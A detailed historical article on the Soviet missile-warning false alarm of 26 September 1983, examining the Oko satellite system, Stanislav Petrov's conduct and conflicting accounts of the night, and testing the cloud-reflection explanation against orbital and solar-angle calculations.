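# The Soviet nuclear false alarm of 26 September 1983 and Stanislav Petrov

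## The satellite warning system before September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites reported that a missile had taken off from a base in the United States. More reports followed, bringing the total to five. The United States had launched nothing. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the shift at the control centre that received the satellites' images, told higher command that the alarm was false. The episode stayed secret until the early 1990s. Petrov then became known abroad as the man who had saved the world, though some specialists in Soviet nuclear forces think that description is too strong. Most of the evidence comes from officers' recollections ten or more years later and physicists' calculations from published orbital data.

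The satellites belonged to a system called Oko (Russian for "eye"), designated US-KS. To understand the alarm, one needs to know how Oko worked and what condition it was in.

### Purpose and warning time

Oko was meant to warn of an American missile attack earlier than radar could. A ground radar cannot detect a missile until it climbs above the horizon, and the curve of the Earth hides a missile launched from the American Great Plains for much of its flight of 25 to 30 minutes. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimated that the radars around the Soviet border gave at most 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites perhaps 30. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, had put the radar warning at only about 10 minutes. On either estimate, the satellites at least doubled the warning time, because they could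 detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch.

The satellites were always meant to work alongside radars. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a 1972 draft design that combined the satellites with the border radars and with over-the-horizon radars, which bounce their signals off the upper atmosphere to reach targets thousands of kilometres away. Sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time, so each layer could be used to check the others.

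The over-the-horizon radars proved unreliable at detecting small launches. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence troops from 1967 to 1986, chaired the commission that tested them. *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility", Поздеев, 2019), a volume for the centenary of his birth, reprints his recollections. Using a model, the commission estimated that the radars had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of detecting a single American missile, 40 to 50 per cent for a group, and near certainty only for a mass launch. It refused to accept the system for service, although one of the two stations went on duty in 1982. So if the satellites reported a handful of missiles, the Soviet military could not reliably check the report until the missiles were due to rise over the radar horizon.

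Oko's main requirement, according to Podvig, was to detect an attack large enough to endanger the Soviet ability to retaliate. It was not required to detect launches of one or a few missiles, or submarine-launched missiles, which in the 1970s could not destroy hardened silos. The system monitored the bases of the Minuteman, the American land-based intercontinental missile.

### From telescope to alarm

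Each satellite was a cylinder 2 metres long and 1.7 metres across. It weighed about 2,400 kilograms at launch, and fuel made up nearly half of that. The main telescope used a mirror about 50 centimetres across to focus infrared light onto a solid-state detector.

The satellite sent its images directly to the ground in real time. The receiving station, Serpukhov-15, was near the village of Kurilovo, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow, and was used only to run these satellites. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellites sent down essentially all of their raw data for processing. American warning satellites filtered their data in orbit and sent down about half a per cent of it. The Soviet arrangement gave engineers a rich record of the Earth's appearance in infrared, but it relied entirely on the software at Serpukhov-15 to distinguish missiles from glare.

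A computer there classified the signals. Forden and colleagues describe the American software for this task and suggest that Soviet engineers could have used a similar filter. The American software discards the slowly varying part of the image, keeps whatever exceeds a set brightness, and compares each bright spot with the same patch of ground ten seconds earlier and later, because a real missile, unlike a natural glint, has usually moved in that time. Once Oko's computer had classified a signal as a launch, it generated an alarm that automatically went up the chain of command, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig's website. The designers were particularly proud of leaving this assessment to computers instead of people.

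The satellites also carried auxiliary sensors, whose images staff at Serpukhov-15, the visual operators, watched by eye. Accounts of the equipment differ. Podvig thinks that several smaller telescopes most likely gave a wide-angle picture of the Earth in infrared and visible light. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, a history of the later Russian warning satellites, describes the first two generations together and gives a nearly opposite account, in which scanning infrared sensors covered the wide field while infrared television cameras zoomed in on a target and helped to determine its path. In both accounts, the operators had a second channel separate from the one that fed the computer, but it came from the same satellite and the same vantage point.

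### The grazing view

Detecting a missile from space is difficult mainly because of the background. Rocket exhaust is bright enough that, by Podvig's calculation, the detector need not be highly sensitive. But sunlight reflected from clouds is also bright in the infrared, and a satellite looking straight down has to tell the two apart. Oko's designers avoided this problem by pointing the telescope past the edge of the Earth. In this grazing view, a rising missile appears against black space once it clears the planet's disc.

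The geometry sets a limit on where the satellite may stand. Take the point where the missile's engine burns out, and let α be the angle of the satellite above the horizon as measured from there. The line from the satellite through the missile has to clear the cloud tops on its way out to space. In the limiting case it just touches them:

cos α = (R + H_clouds) / (R + H_burnout)

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres. With cloud tops at 10 kilometres and burnout at 200 kilometres, the ratio is 0.971 and α is about 14 degrees. Podvig put the limit at 12 to 15 degrees in 1994 and at about 12 degrees in 2002. If the satellite is above this angle, measured from the horizontal at the missile, sunlit cloud lies behind the exhaust.

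With this geometry, the satellite needed only a single line of detectors, because a telescope trained on the rim of the Earth can cover a strip of launch sites some 3,000 kilometres wide with a field of view only about 0.1 degree deep. But the satellite had to hold its aim to better than 0.1 degree, which meant stabilising it on three axes and probably orienting it by the stars.

The choice of wavelength probably added a second protection against false alarms from reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe that the designers used narrow bands around 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust radiate strongly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight at those wavelengths. Near the edge of the Earth, reflected light travels a long way through the lower air before it reaches the satellite, so the gases should absorb most of it. They also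 absorb the missile's light at first, and the detector cannot register it until the missile reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres in the shorter band, or 30 to 40 in the longer. On this reading, the designers gave up detecting the first minute or so of the flight to get fewer false alarms, but the protection failed on 26 September.

A telescope aimed past the United States into space will point close to the Sun at certain hours. Podvig calculated that direct light at sunset could cut a satellite's useful observation time to between 160 and 180 minutes, though only for the one or two satellites passing the highest point of their orbits at that time. The remedy was to have more than one satellite watching at once, so that glare would be unlikely to blind them all.

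### The orbit

Oko's satellites used a Molniya-type orbit, a long ellipse named after the Soviet communications satellites that first flew it, to keep a grazing view of the Minuteman bases for hours at a time. According to Podvig, the orbit was tilted about 63 degrees to the equator, with an apogee (highest point) of about 39,700 kilometres, a lowest point of about 600 kilometres and a period of about 718 minutes. That is half the time the Earth takes to rotate once relative to the stars, so each satellite circled the Earth twice a day and returned over the same places.

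Kepler's third law shows that these figures fit together. It ties the period T to a, half the length of the ellipse:

T = 2π √(a³ / μ)

where μ, which stands for the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². Adding the Earth's radius to the average of the two heights gives a = (39,700 + 600)/2 + 6,378 = 26,528 kilometres. T is then about 43,000 seconds, or 717 minutes.

The figures in the 2000 article fail the same test. Forden and colleagues give the satellites a high point of roughly 32,000 kilometres, a low point of 1,200 kilometres and a period of 12 hours. Those heights imply a semi-major axis of 22,978 kilometres and a period of about 9.6 hours. A satellite on such an orbit would circle the Earth about two and a half times a day and drift out of step with the bases it had to watch. The 12-hour period is right, so the heights must be wrong.

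The two articles also disagree about what lay under the apogee. The 2000 article places it over northern Europe, while Podvig's 1994 article places it over northern Africa, at roughly 35 degrees north and 10 degrees east. The African location fits the geometry better. A satellite 39,700 kilometres above that point would be almost exactly on the horizon as seen from a missile launched from Malmstrom Air Force Base, a Minuteman base in Montana. A satellite at the same height over southern Norway would be about 20 degrees above the horizon, too high for a grazing view.

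The Oko satellites followed long elliptical orbits and slowed down as they climbed. They travelled at about 10 kilometres a second at their lowest point and about 1.5 at their highest, so they spent most of each orbit high above the northern hemisphere. Each satellite reached its highest point twice a day, but only one of those passes gave it the right angle on the American bases. According to Podvig, each satellite was useful for about six hours a day, so round-the-clock coverage required at least four.

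The United States chose geostationary satellites, which seem simpler because each stays above one point on the equator. Experience and cost explain the Soviet choice of a different orbit better than the limits of Soviet detectors do. The Soviet Union had flown Molniya satellites since 1965 but launched its first geostationary satellite only in 1974, after the warning programme had begun. Early Oko satellites also lasted only about two years on average, and replacing them in the higher orbit would have cost more. The usual explanation is that Soviet detectors could not cope with looking down at the Earth. Podvig accepts this as part of the answer but points out that a geostationary satellite over the Atlantic could have had the same grazing view, so weak detectors alone cannot explain the choice.

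### How many satellites, and in what condition

The full design called for nine satellites, in nine orbital planes about 40 degrees apart, following one another at intervals of 160 minutes. Forden and colleagues write as if all nine were in orbit on the night of the alarm, and other accounts often give the same number. Podvig's launch table, published two years after their paper, shows seven in orbit that night.

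| Satellite | Launch | Orbital slot | Estimated end of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1278 | 19 June 1981 | 4 | 5 July 1984 |
| Cosmos-1317 | 31 October 1981 | 9 | 26 January 1984 |
| Cosmos-1341 | 3 March 1982 | 5 | 1 February 1984 |
| Cosmos-1348 | 7 April 1982 | 9 | 22 July 1984 |
| Cosmos-1367 | 20 May 1982 | 1 | 30 September 1984 |
| Cosmos-1382 | 25 June 1982 | 7 | 29 September 1984 |
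| Cosmos-1409 | 22 September 1982 | 2 | 5 January 1987 |

The end dates are estimates based on tracking data, which show when an Oko satellite stopped making the orbit corrections it needed every 70 to 90 days. A satellite could in principle keep correcting its orbit after its telescope failed, so the evidence supports no figure more precise than "about seven" working satellites. It does rule out nine, which the constellation first reached in June 1987.

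Seven satellites were enough to keep at least one on watch at all times, but not always two. Forden and colleagues identify Cosmos-1382 as the satellite on watch during the alarm. It flew in slot 7, and slots 6 and 8 were empty. If the planes were evenly spaced and each watch lasted six hours, the satellites in slots 5 and 9 overlapped with Cosmos-1382 for only about forty minutes at each end of its watch, and it would have been the only one watching around its apogee.

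Slot 6 was empty because the satellite the Soviet Union launched for it on 8 July 1983 never reached its working orbit and blew itself up. The programme had a poor record. Another satellite, launched in April, blew itself up in August. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and by Podvig's count these charges destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before the designers removed them in 1983. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days.

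Votintsev blamed the programme's delays on software problems as well as the unreliable early spacecraft. According to the account that Поздеев reprints, the system went on combat duty in reduced form in 1978 and in full in 1982, but its capabilities still "left much to be desired". The 1978 date means little, because no more than two satellites were working at any time that year, and until early 1981 their orbits lay some 30 degrees too far west to cover the Minuteman bases at all.

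Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, disputes the 1982 date. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), which aims to deflate the Petrov story, quotes him as saying that in September 1983 the satellite layer was still "under pilot operation" and outside the control loop, and that its duty officers had no experience. If so, the alarm mattered much less than most accounts suggest. But Lata was writing in 2020, and the article doesn't say what post he held in 1983, whereas Votintsev commanded the troops who ran the system and had no obvious reason to overstate its readiness while admitting its faults. Podvig also wrote in 1994 that the satellites joined the command and control system in 1982. The claim of inexperience also fits Petrov poorly, since he spent most working days refining Oko's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

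Lata is probably right about Oko's condition in practice. Russia Matters also reports that Oko entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Most likely, Oko was formally on combat duty and connected to higher command while its engineers were still discovering the errors it made.

### The political setting

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were tense in 1983. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner. The false alarm came three weeks later, according to Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025). The United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and hardliners in the Kremlin were increasingly convinced that an American attack was imminent, according to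 GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017).

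## The night of 26 September 1983 in the control centre

Petrov is the source for nearly every account of what happened in the control centre. David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* reported his story in 1999 and again in the book *The Dead Hand* (2009), and Petrov kept giving interviews until at least 2015. He did not fill in the log during the alarm, for which a commission later reprimanded him, so there is no minute-by-minute record from his desk to check his accounts against. General Votintsev also described the night, but he reached the centre only after the alarm was over.

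According to all the interviews, a siren sounded, the computer reported five launches, and Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. The interviews differ on how quickly he told them, what evidence he based this on, and what his instructions allowed.

### Petrov's post and duties

Petrov was 44 and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, according to Russia Matters, which also reports that he regularly worked 12-hour shifts at the centre to keep up with the system. In *Nuclear War*, an interview for the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*, Libak (2004) reports that Petrov was on duty that night only because he was standing in for a friend. Both can be true if he often worked shifts but was not scheduled for this one.

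The shift began on the evening of 25 September. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, which draws on Hoffman's book, gives the evening of the 26th, but that would put the alarm a day late. Petrov sat upstairs behind safety glass and looked down into the operations room, where electronic maps of the Soviet Union and the United States covered the back wall. He told Libak he had a crew of about 100, but a Knight Ridder interview that the Sun Journal carried in December 2004 gives 80 technicians and 40 officers.

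Sources disagree about whether Petrov's job included judging the alarm. Forden and colleagues write that the centre had to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them to the main warning centre, the command post that oversaw both the satellites and the radars. Deutschlandfunk's *Wollte nicht schuld sein am Dritten Weltkrieg* (2013) also describes his task as assessing the report. According to PIR Center, however, the duty officer had to report the signal, and the main warning centre then analysed it by checking it against other sensors.

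The evidence favours the view that Petrov had some duty to assess the alarm. According to all three of the 2004 interviews, he had helped to write the instructions for the post, so he knew what they required. Lebedev's *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized* (2004) reports that Votintsev called Petrov's actions correct, and Votintsev had no need to defend a subordinate's breach of orders twenty years later. But the instructions seem to have restricted the evidence Petrov could use. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), based on an interview for the thirtieth anniversary, describes a protocol under which the duty officer had to decide from the computer's readouts alone. If that is right, Petrov was entitled to make a judgement but went outside the rules by considering other evidence.

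Petrov had no power to launch missiles. Podvig told Korducki that Petrov held a data-monitoring post several layers down the chain of command and could neither approve nor stop a retaliatory strike.

### The alarm

Deutschlandfunk puts the first alarm at 00:15, when Petrov was drinking tea with an assistant. Lebedev puts it at 00:30. Most other accounts give only "shortly after midnight", so 00:15 is best treated as approximate.

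A siren sounded and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov told the BBC that he sat staring at it for a few seconds, unable to move. A light was flashing at one of the American bases on the wall map. He told Libak that the base was on the east coast, but this must be a mistake, since the Minuteman bases were all far inland. Russia Matters identifies the base as Malmstrom in Montana.

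The computer had also rated its own report as highly reliable, so nothing on the display gave Petrov reason to doubt it. Petrov remembered the rating as "highest" when he spoke to the BBC, and he said much the same in a 2015 interview published in TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). Korducki, following Hoffman, gives it as "high reliability".

The operators in the room below jumped up and looked towards Petrov's window. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work, according to the Sun Journal. In an Associated Press interview published in The Times of Israel as *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), he recalled that the team was close to panic and that he feared "it's all over" if panic set in.

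About a minute after the first alarm, the siren went off again for a second missile. Alarms for a third, fourth and fifth followed, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". According to Libak, the centre's M-10 computer, which could work out a missile's type, path and point of impact, classified all five as Minutemen.

### The calls and the wait

In some versions, Petrov did not report the alarm. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, and the paper Forden wrote with Podvig and Postol says Petrov took no action. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches, then describes him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. Petrov's own accounts explain the discrepancy, because in every interview that describes a call, he says he reported the alarm to his superiors as false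 rather than as an attack.

The accounts differ more on when he called and whom he reached.

| Account | When Petrov reported a false alarm | Who received the report | Time he had, or waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votintsev, in Lebedev | Within a minute | All the command posts | Not given |
| Petrov, in Libak | In a second call, after weighing the evidence | The main warning centre | 8 to 10 minutes to decide |
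| Petrov, in the Sun Journal | After looking at the data | His superiors | 15 minutes' wait |
| Petrov, in the BBC interview | After some hesitation | The duty officer at army headquarters | 23 minutes' wait |
| Petrov, in The Times of Israel | After the fifth launch, by the order of the story | His commander | Not given |
| Petrov, in a 2018 TASS article that PIR Center quotes | Two minutes later | "The command" | Not given |

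Libak's version may explain much of the disagreement, because it contains two calls. In the first, made as soon as the launches appeared, Petrov blurted out to the duty officer at the main warning centre that this was insane. The officer answered that he could see the report too and told Petrov to do his job. Petrov gave his verdict only in the second call. He could therefore be remembered as reporting at once or as hesitating, depending on which call a person recalled. The Sun Journal describes him with the intercom in one hand and the telephone in the other, which also suggests that he spoke to his superiors more than once.

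The shortest times deserve caution. Votintsev was not in the room and learned the story from Petrov afterwards. TASS published its article more than a year after Petrov's death in May 2017, so the quotation must come from an earlier conversation. "Two minutes" also has no clear starting point. If the alarms came a minute apart, the fifth sounded about four minutes after the first:

first alarm at 0 minutes, second at 1, third at 2, fourth at 3, fifth at 4

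A call two minutes after the first alarm would then have come before the computer had reported five missiles. If Petrov made his decision partly because there were only five, either the later alarms must have come sooner or the two minutes must be counted from a later alarm.

It is also uncertain whether Petrov had decided the first alarm was false before the later ones came. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says he had, and that he kept to that view when four more launches appeared. Libak's interview partly supports this. Petrov recalled thinking, after the first alarm, that a single missile did not make a nuclear war, just as the signal flashed again. He seems to have doubted the first report, but in Libak's account he declared it false only after all five alarms.

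After the call, Petrov could only wait. He told the BBC that after 23 minutes he realised nothing had happened. By then a real missile would have been close to its target, and radar should have been tracking it for some time. The Sun Journal gives 15 minutes, which is closer to when radar would first have detected a missile. Petrov also told Lebedev that at most five minutes passed between his decision and the end of the incident. If he decided within two minutes, that is too short for radar to have confirmed or ruled out an attack, and it fits the commotion in the room better than the wait for proof. According to Lebedev, senior officers arrived about an hour later.

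### Petrov's reasons

Petrov gave several reasons for his decision over the years. Not all of them could have helped him at the time.

The reason Petrov gave most often was that five missiles were too few. He had been trained to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds, launched together to destroy the Soviet ability to retaliate. He told Lebedev that the United States had a thousand missiles ready, and that five "wouldn't wipe us out". He told Libak that the Americans had no defence against Soviet missiles, so an attack would have been suicidal, and a token attack made even less sense. This was a good reason, and it didn't depend on anyone else's data. Its weakness is that the launches appeared one by one, so in the first few minutes he could not know that the count would stop at five.

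The second reason was that Oko was new. Libak describes the system as still so raw that engineers like Petrov largely had to interpret its data themselves. Petrov told the Associated Press that he trusted the ground radars more than the satellites, and his work on the software gave him grounds for this. But he also told TIME that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms, and he told Libak that he knew of no other incident like this one. Podvig told Korducki that false alarms were relatively common and that the Soviet military had procedures for checking them. Perhaps Petrov meant that he had never seen a false alarm for several missiles with so high a rating. Oko's newness was a reason to doubt any alarm it produced, but it did not show that this one was false.

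Petrov gave a related reason in his BBC interview, saying that the alert was suspiciously strong and clear. A reported launch had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer accepted it, and he was not sure that a target could pass them all in those circumstances. Passing every check could plausibly suggest an error to someone who maintained the algorithms and had watched many American test launches through the same satellites, though a layman would take it as proof of an attack. Petrov did not explain in the interview how many checks a real launch would have passed.

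The visual operators gave Petrov better evidence. He told Libak that a launch normally appeared on the monitors as a bright funnel that grew longer until it vanished behind the curve of the Earth. He had seen this often. That night, the computer reported five launches, but the monitors showed no such trail. According to the BBC, the operators told him they had registered nothing, though it calls them "satellite radar operators", confusing them with radar crews.

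In some interviews, Petrov said that the rules forbade him to use the visual operators' information, while in others he said that its absence helped him to decide. PIR Center treats this as a sign that he embroidered his story, but the statements are compatible, because an officer can be influenced by evidence he has no authority to rely on. In the BBC interview, Petrov said both that the operators saw nothing and that the protocol ranked them as a support service whose reports could not override the computer. PIR Center makes a better point about *The Man Who Saved the World*, the film in which Petrov played himself. In the film, he holds back his report until the last moment while he waits for the operators, which is hard to reconcile with a call after one or two minutes.

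Of the evidence Petrov cited, the empty monitors bear most directly on whether missiles had taken off. He could have had this information within minutes. It came from the same satellite as the computer's alert, but through a different channel.

Radar is the weakest of the reasons. Petrov told the Associated Press that the absence of radar confirmation informed his decision, and Russia Matters and Korducki repeat this. The warning times rule it out for an early call. A border radar could detect a missile only in the last 10 to 15 minutes of a flight of 25 to 30 minutes:

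earliest radar detection: 25 − 15 = 10 minutes after launch

latest radar detection: 30 − 10 = 20 minutes after launch

Two minutes after the alarm, radar would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were on the way, so the lack of detections gave Petrov no evidence either way. The Associated Press article itself notes that radar picked up missiles only well after launch. If he used the full 8 to 10 minutes that he described to Libak, he had at most reached the point when radar might begin to detect something. The lack of detections could confirm his judgement later, while he waited, and he may have merged the judgement and the confirmation in memory.

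The over-the-horizon radars are a possible exception, but Votintsev's commission estimated that they would have missed a real group of missiles 50 to 60 per cent of the time. If Petrov had initially thought an attack as likely as not, a report that such a radar had detected nothing would have lowered the probability only to between 33 and 38 per cent. None of the interviews mentions such a report.

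One of Petrov's recollections conflicts with the time of day in the United States. He told Libak that just before midnight he had noticed on his monitor that the line between day and night divided the country down the middle, and that the sudden change to darkness might have confused the satellite. But midnight in Moscow was four in the afternoon in New York, and all of the mainland United States outside Alaska was in daylight. He may have mixed a detail from the later investigation into his memory of the night.

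His accounts of his motives also vary. He told TIME in 2015 that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. In the Associated Press interview the same year, he said he had no time for such thoughts and had to decide how far to trust the computer. His 2004 answer to Lebedev is consistent with both. He said he reminded himself of the responsibility whenever he came on duty, but once the alarm sounded there was only work.

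Petrov consistently said that he had been unsure. He put the odds at 50-50 in interviews with the BBC, TIME and the Associated Press, and told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, although he had reported the false alarm in a firm voice. His answers varied on whether another officer would have done the same. He told Libak that it was hard to know, but nine years later he told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey, and that the Soviet Union was lucky to have had him on shift.

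### The "red button"

Lebedev's article describes Petrov poised over a red button marked "START" that would launch a counter-strike, which would have let him decide whether to begin a nuclear war. This is almost certainly wrong. Libak describes a red button marked "Start" that flashed when the satellite detected a missile, the Sun Journal describes a red light on the computer, and the BBC interview describes a screen reading "launch". The Russian word *старт* can mean the launch of a rocket. The sign most likely meant that the Americans had launched something, and was changed in retelling and translation into an order for Petrov to start something.

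Petrov did once describe a real button. PIR Center quotes a 2019 article in *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, also published after his death, in which he says that the duty officer's desk had a button under a metal cap with a lead seal, but that no wires led to it. Lieutenant General Lata told PIR Center that Serpukhov-15 never had a red button. By either account, Petrov had no button that could launch a missile.

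### Whether the alarm had already gone up the chain

The popular story depends more on whether the alarm reached only Petrov until he telephoned his superiors. If so, he could have kept it from them, but most of the evidence suggests that it reached others before he called.

Petrov told Libak that the duty officer at the main warning centre, about 100 kilometres away, had automatically received the same report. In Petrov's account of the first call, that officer could already see it. This is among the more credible details in the interviews because it makes Petrov's part smaller. It also fits the system's automatic forwarding, which Podvig told Korducki extended to the command centres of the air defence forces and the General Staff.

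It is less certain how far up the chain of command the alerts went that night. Russia Matters states that they went automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues, writing in 2000, said only that they might have, inferring this from Petrov's recollection that the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had sent his report up the chain. This is consistent with automatic forwarding if by "report" he meant his own confirmation of an attack.

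The main warning centre, at least, very probably received the alarm as soon as Petrov did. He could not have suppressed it. The officers there still needed a judgement from the people who ran the satellites, and Petrov told them that the alarm was false.

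## Why the satellites reported launches

Petrov judged the alarm false without knowing its cause. Two explanations have since been confused with each other. General Votintsev recalled that a Soviet inquiry had blamed the warning software, which could not handle certain effects of the Sun. This explanation rests only on his memory of the inquiry. In 2000, Forden, Podvig and Postol used orbital calculations and a guess about the weather to propose that sunlight reflected from high clouds over Montana had triggered the alarm.

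### The Soviet inquiry

The search for the cause began that night. Major General Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded the unit at Serpukhov-15 from 1983 to 1988, reached the command post after Petrov had made his report (his recollections appear in the volume by Поздеев). The unit's analysis group was already at work when Votintsev arrived. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the crew on duty had checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, which would mean that the fault lay in the design.

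The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, then appointed a commission. Votintsev recalled that Valentin Varennikov, first deputy chief of the General Staff, chaired it, and that he and Anatoly Savin, Oko's general designer, were the deputies. Yevgeny Gavrilin, then a colonel in the directorate that ordered such systems for the military, says the chairman was Vitaly Shabanov, a deputy defence minister. Votintsev is probably the better witness on this point, since he was in the room when Varennikov reported to Ustinov.

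Gavrilin's account is more useful on how the investigators worked. He served on a subcommission under Votintsev that met near Serpukhov for three days and nights, with almost no sleep. He points out that air crash investigators have wreckage and witnesses, but this failure had occurred on a spacecraft, and the group was lucky if any telemetry survived. Each side also had an interest in blaming the other. Votintsev and his officers blamed the developers and the directorate that had ordered the system, while the designers' representative blamed the crews who operated it. Gavrilin feared that the better debaters would win and that nobody would find the real cause.

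Only Votintsev, who belonged to one of these camps, directly stated what the commission found. He wrote that the combat program had not been fully worked out for increased solar activity. That finding blamed the program, as he had wanted, though Ustinov accepted the commission's report without objection.

Votintsev's sentence does not mention clouds or reflections. Podvig paraphrases it in his 2025 paper as a failure to process the signal correctly in difficult lighting. In his 2002 history, Podvig had already attributed the alarm to software that could not cope with "sun reflections", but he cited *Reducing a Common Danger*, Forden's 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, for that explanation. The reflections therefore seem to have come from the Western reconstruction.

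"Solar activity" normally means flares and other outbursts on the Sun. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned list on GlobalSecurity.org, describes radio noise from the Sun that set off warnings at the Soviet warning radar in Riga in April 1980 and at two others in December 1982. But radio noise does not affect an infrared telescope, and a flare barely changes the amount of infrared sunlight. Particles from a flare can produce false spots in a detector in space, though none of the accounts mentions this. Votintsev also commanded the radars, and he may have used the familiar phrase "solar activity" loosely to mean glare.

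His account has other weaknesses. He dates the alarm to July 1983, describes a mass launch, and says that Petrov kept the false information from the main warning centre. Sobinov gives the night of 25 to 26 September, describes launches of single missiles, and says that the information did go there. *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022) reports that a semi-official Russian history also gives July, possibly in error. The month matters because the cloud explanation depends on the September equinox. Sobinov and Petrov both served at the centre and agree on September, so September is much more likely.

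### The cloud explanation

Forden and colleagues introduce their explanation with the words "the guess now is". It runs as follows.

Cosmos-1382, the satellite on watch, was approaching its apogee and pointed towards the edge of the Earth, where Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay. Scattered clouds high over the base were above much of the air that would otherwise have absorbed the light they reflected, so more of it reached the satellite.

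Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little of it reaches any one observer. Near the equinox, however, the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. A mirror reflection is many times brighter than scattered light. The computer misidentified the first bright cloud as a missile, then reported more launches as other clouds began to reflect the Sun, for a total of five.

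This account explains why the launches appeared one after another, as they would if separate clouds lit up in turn. It also explains why the visual operators did not see the lengthening bright trail they were looking for, since a glint on a cloud would not produce one. It is compatible with the inquiry's finding, because bright clouds would have set off an alarm only if the software misclassified them as missiles. A filter like the American one, which checks whether a bright spot has moved, should have rejected a patch of cloud.

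Sunlight reflected from clouds is a better explanation if Oko used the shorter of its two possible infrared bands. In that band, the air stops blocking a missile's infrared light at about the height of the highest clouds over Montana. In the longer band, that height is far above any ordinary cloud, so even a very bright reflection would probably not have reached the satellite.

There is little evidence that the high clouds were there. Forden and colleagues cite no weather record and write "if there were indeed high clouds". Cloud observations from Great Falls, the city next to the base, would be an obvious way to check.

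This was probably not the first such alignment since the system became operational the year before, although Forden suggested elsewhere that it may have been. The satellites had been watching the Minuteman bases since early 1981 and had already passed through five equinoxes. Cosmos-1382, in orbit since June 1982, had been through two. If the alignment was the trigger, something else must have been unusual that night, perhaps the clouds.

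### Checking the angles

Forden and colleagues do not say how high the Sun stood over Montana. The rough calculation that follows is not theirs.

A level mirror reflects light at the same angle at which it arrives, so a flat cloud top can reflect sunlight to a satellite only when the Sun and the satellite are equally high above the horizon, in opposite compass directions. Oko's grazing view required the satellite to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the missile. The Sun must therefore also have been less than about 12 degrees up, which happens only soon after sunrise or shortly before sunset.

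The usual time for the alarm, 00:15 in Moscow, was 20:15 Greenwich time on 25 September, because Moscow was still on summer time. In Montana it was a quarter past two in the afternoon. The Sun's height h follows from

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

Here φ is the latitude of Malmstrom, 47.5 degrees. The Sun's angle from the equator, δ, was about −0.9 degrees, since the equinox had passed two days earlier. H is the angle through which the Sun has moved since it was due south, at 15 degrees an hour. It had been due south of Malmstrom at about 19:17 Greenwich time, 58 minutes before the alarm, so H was 14.5 degrees. Then

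sin h = 0.737 × (−0.016) + 0.676 × 1.000 × 0.968 = 0.64

and h is about 40 degrees, more than three times the limit. Choosing another base does not help. Over the other five Minuteman bases the Sun stood between about 35 and 44 degrees high.

The Sun's direction is wrong too. If Podvig's position for the apogee is right, Cosmos-1382 was north-east of Malmstrom, so a level cloud over Malmstrom could have mirrored sunlight to the satellite at apogee only if the Sun was low in the south-west. Near the equinox the Sun rises almost due east and sets almost due west, and it is still more than 30 degrees up when it is in the south-west. On these figures, the reflection was impossible at any hour of that day. The same objection applies to the statement by Forden and colleagues that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have met the Sun at the moment of the alarm.

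A wrong clock time could remove part of the difficulty, but the error would have to be about four hours, because the Sun did not sink below 12 degrees at Malmstrom until about 04:00 Moscow time. It set at about 05:15. Coincidentally, an alarm at 00:15 Greenwich time would have come at 04:15 in Moscow, when the Sun was about 10 degrees above the horizon at Malmstrom. The line between day and night ran roughly from Minnesota to Texas at that time, which fits Petrov's recollection that it divided the United States down the middle.

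Someone may therefore have confused the two time zones, either in reporting the hour or in reconstructing the geometry. But the accounts that give a time consistently put the alarm shortly after midnight in Moscow, and nothing in them suggests that the centre's clocks showed Greenwich time. The later hour would also correct only the Sun's height, not its direction. The Sun would have been close to due west, so the satellite would have had to be close to due east, well away from its apogee.

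Tilted ice crystals in high clouds are another possible cause. Flat crystals can act as tiny mirrors, but they would have had to tilt by about 35 degrees to reflect the early-afternoon Sun towards Cosmos-1382, and in calm air they usually float within a few degrees of level. In a cloud of tumbling crystals, some would have the right tilt at any moment, but the cloud would scatter sunlight widely and lack the extra brightness of a mirror-like reflection.

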